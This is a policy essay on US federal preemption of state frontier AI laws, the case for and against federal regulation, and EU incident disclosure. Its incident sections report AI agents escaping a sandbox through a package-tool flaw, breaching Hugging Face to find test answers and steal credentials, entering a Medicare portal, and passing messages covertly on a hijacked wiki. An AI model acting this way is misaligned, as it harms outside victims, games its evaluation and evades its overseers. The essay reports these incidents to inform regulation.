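On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to replace existing and future state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", something the order could not do. The framework has no legal force of its own. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

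The House discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said in a document that this would preempt California's training-data law and part of its law on watermarks. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards that replaced those state laws.

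Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this proposal offered federal duties to replace state ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July, narrowed the clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. Read alone, the word "new" would clearly stop Massachusetts from passing its own version of SB 53, but it leaves room to argue that laws already in force would survive.

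Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, made the clause a floor, so state laws that protect people more than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. That rule is difficult to apply. Illinois requires an audit if a developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, while the July bill would require one if revenue exceeds $50 million and spending on AI reaches $1 billion. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would need an audit only under Illinois law, while one with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need one only under the July bill. Neither rule is plainly more protective, so Congress would have to say whether to compare whole laws or single duties, and who makes the comparison.

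California and Illinois have been preparing for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Illinois allows a similar substitution, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

Governors of both parties have proposed dividing AI regulation between Congress and the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and let states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, takes much the same view, and Keith quotes him objecting to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Under this division,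 states should be most willing to give up their frontier safety laws, provided that Congress replaces them.

### Whether different state laws burden companies

The largest estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and it does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

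CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only one of the laws enacted by then, SB 53, was a general safety law for frontier developers.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives a better example of a burden. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He argues that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. They are a serious problem for a small chatbot company operating nationwide, but the full duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

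Law firms disagree about how much the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's act "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a de facto national standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. All these firms can earn fees by advising companies on compliance, so they have some reason to emphasize the differences.

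The texts support the second reading for now. A developer can write one framework for all three states, hire one auditor for Illinois, and report every incident within 72 hours. It would still deal with three state agencies and pay fees in two states, a small cost for a company with $500 million in revenue. The burden would grow if states set conflicting test standards or different limits on release. None had done so by early December 2026, and both California and New York had dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases before their laws were final.

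## Whether the absence of federal law was a defect

By the end of 2024, the arguments for passing a federal law on frontier AI and for waiting were familiar in Washington. Some of them can now be checked against the AI incidents of 2026. The European Union has also begun to enforce the kind of disclosure law that Congress never passed.

### The case for a federal law

Supporters of a federal law argued mainly that developers do not bear the full cost of a large accident, that outsiders lack information that developers have, that competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage, and that voluntary measures and lawsuits do not correct these problems.

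Gabriel Weil's 2024 argument for stricter liability rests on the claim that a company can lose no more than it is worth, so it would not bear the full cost of a larger harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan objects that charging developers for every harm could keep useful models off the market. That is a reason to decide carefully how much they should pay, but it doesn't excuse a company for skipping a cheap precaution, such as sealing a test environment properly.

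In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems and had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The main objection is that anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and independent researchers often do, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company is using only internally.

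Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." At the start of 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that AI companies put market share ahead of the effects on society. The main objection to a federal law is that Chinese developers could ignore it, so it might turn a race between companies into a race between countries. In 2024, though, the leading American developers seemed to be competing mainly with one another.

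In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step, but thought government would have to make sure companies complied. The objection is that voluntary commitments and lawsuits had not had much time to work. At the end of 2024, the White House commitments were 17 months old, and no injury suit against a frontier developer had gone to judgment. Courts can also adapt to the facts of each case, whereas Congress has to anticipate them.

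### The case for waiting

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence, and in 2024 the evidence of catastrophic risk was thin. That January, RAND published an experiment in which some teams planned a biological attack with a chatbot and others with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But uncertainty is a weak argument against a reporting duty, because reports are one way for officials to find out how large the risk is. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this point about incident reports in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think these reports should be due before anyone can prove that an event was dangerous.

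Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds become outdated. Her argument soon became stronger as developers began using much more reinforcement learning after pre-training, rewarding models for solving problems correctly. Ball notes that many earlier thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. He adds that today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually applies to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball still supports regulating frontier developers, but he would regulate the company instead of the model, which would also cover models that it uses only internally.

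The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. But the main reporting proposal of 2024 covered at most 15 companies, all of them rich. By 2025, Sam Altman had also turned against government approval of new models, so he seems not to have expected OpenAI to gain from it. Large companies may still have influenced the law in a less obvious way, since CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

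The effect of regulation on the United States' lead in AI depends on what the law requires. S. 5616 would have allowed a 90-day review, which could matter when rivals release new models every few months. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, too little to affect anyone's lead. The Center for AI Policy argued that the EU and South Korea had regulated AI without hampering progress. That claim was premature, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025 and South Korea's law had only just passed.

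The House task force preferred small steps, partly because AI was changing quickly. A bad statute can last for decades, and courts are still working out how Section 230, written in 1996, applies to chatbots. Congress can reduce this risk by giving a law an expiry date, as it does with the Defense Production Act, or by letting an agency adjust the details. But waiting can also have permanent effects, because once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later law can recover the copies. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, writing that people know too little to control a technology well early on, and that by the time its effects are clear, it is hard to control.

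### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of the filters that normally block such work. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that the test environment had no internet connection except through a tool for installing software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that tool and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to their test, and collected passwords and access keys over a weekend. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents and said it had learned of the attack from that announcement.

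It seems no federal law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. Breach laws mostly apply to the victim. European data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal data breach, whoever the attacker was. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

California's law, the only state frontier law then in force, defines incidents so narrowly that it may not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena add that officials could not judge whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe without details that only a report would give them. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI could have complied with little more than a date and a short summary.

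The federal rules of 2024 would have helped only a little. If BIS had finished its rule, and if the unreleased model had used more than 10^26 operations, officials might have learned by the spring, from OpenAI's red-team results, that it was developing a model with strong hacking abilities. They would not have heard about the breach in time, because OpenAI's quarterly notice would have been due on 15 July, before the company knew what its agents had done. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. Hugging Face could not have read the answers, because they would have been confidential. Under Order 14110, developers also had to report how they kept intruders out of their systems, but not how they contained their own models.

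Two failed bills from 2024 might have done more. S. 5616 would have required developers to follow red-teaming standards, which could have covered the security of the test environment. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours that a model had acted without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The breach was also an unusually good case for a lawsuit, because OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described how it weakened the safeguards, and could afford to pay damages. Yet Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, thinks Hugging Face would find it hard to prove fault, since relaxing the safeguards for such a test may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew. Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue, but a public interest law group sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible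 for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, but Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance system, did not notice when an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The agent had been told to research medical spending, and it retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents that the government gave to parliament.

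OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. The message went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

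Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to warn with partial information. He also told the inquiry that Altman had not known about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others at OpenAI had.

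OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had decided for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon added that a law could set the standard that OpenAI had been trying to work out during its investigation.

The federal rules of 2024 would have changed nothing in this case. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report red-team test results, but the agent was researching medical spending, not taking part in a test. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering the incident if the break-in counted as a loss of control. If the Act's 72-hour reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the Commerce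 Department, and Australia would probably have depended on American officials to pass it on. A duty to warn the victim directly would work better. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### What the EU shows about mandatory disclosure

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act is the closer comparison for the United States because it covers American companies. Their duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

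The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It gives them five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

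The companies have supplied information under these rules. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the summer's break-ins before disclosing them publicly, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and the Commission has since sent more than 30. The Commission also does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes companies less afraid to file one.

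But the Commission can learn from a report only what the company knows and chooses to include. Over two months, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered this, and that the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in November that officials had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

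The legal scope is also disputed. A serious incident has to involve harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a hijacked wiki that nobody was using may not count. Four members of the European Parliament say the rules do not cover research and testing, which is when the 2026 incidents happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

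Enforcement has been slow. The AI Office has about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission had fined no frontier developer under these rules by early December 2026, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. An open letter summarized by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them.

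No reliable figure seems to exist for what the EU's duties cost a frontier developer. They also have a political downside, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Even so, the EU's experience weakens the argument that mandatory disclosure is unworkable. The largest developers already write disclosure documents for the EU, so a similar American duty would add little work. European officials may now know more about an incident at an American company than the US government does. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries, but only under an agreement that protects it.

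The EU is a less useful comparison on compensation, because it shelved its plans for AI liability rules and so has not settled who pays either.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the claims on both sides are about facts, so the events of 2025 and 2026 could strengthen or weaken them:

| Claim | Effect of events | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do not bear the full cost of an accident | Somewhat stronger | Agents harmed outsiders, but caused no disaster |
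| Outsiders cannot see what developers know | Much stronger | Australia depended on an email from OpenAI |
| Competition punishes the careful firm | Stronger | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| Voluntary measures and lawsuits are not enough | Stronger on warning victims, unsettled on compensation | OpenAI had no fixed deadline, and the suits are unfinished |
| The risks were too uncertain | Weaker | Agents from several developers broke into real systems |
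| Compute thresholds age badly | Stronger | Reasoning models gained ability after pre-training |
| Early rules favor large firms | Unsettled | State laws spare small firms but resemble large firms' own practice |
| Regulation could cost the US its lead | Unsettled | No American rule was strict enough to test this |
| A wrong rule is hard to undo | Somewhat weaker | Colorado rewrote its AI law before it took effect |

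Executives' statements add to the evidence on competition from Anthropic's own policy. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. The call for a joint slowdown suggests that companies could not safely slow down alone. But these executives could also gain from a slowdown that protected their lead over smaller rivals, which weakens this evidence.

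There is less uncertainty about risk than before, though some remains. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, and Anthropic had reported three similar break-ins by its own models. But Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The incidents did harm, but much less than the catastrophes that most of the bills describe.

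The lack of a reporting duty was a defect even by the standards of people who wanted to wait. They said officials knew too little to regulate well, and officials could have learned more from reports at a low cost. A good rule would have covered training runs, test results and, unlike the 2024 draft, incidents inside the company.

The government's lack of power to stop a release is harder to judge. A license for public release would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which are a better argument for standards on how developers contain their models. But the break-ins are also evidence of what such models could do if criminals had them, which is the danger a license is supposed to address.

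Opinions on licensing also depend on values, which incident reports cannot settle. Suppose two people agree that unlicensed models carry a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that licensing would remove this risk but cost $3 billion a year in delayed products. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so someone who cares only about average results would reject licensing. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their homes, might accept it.

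People also disagree about whether the company or the government should have the final say over a release. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, AP reports, while Senator Elizabeth Warren says technology billionaires cannot be trusted to do so. Better information about the risks would help both sides predict what a company might do, but it might not settle this disagreement.
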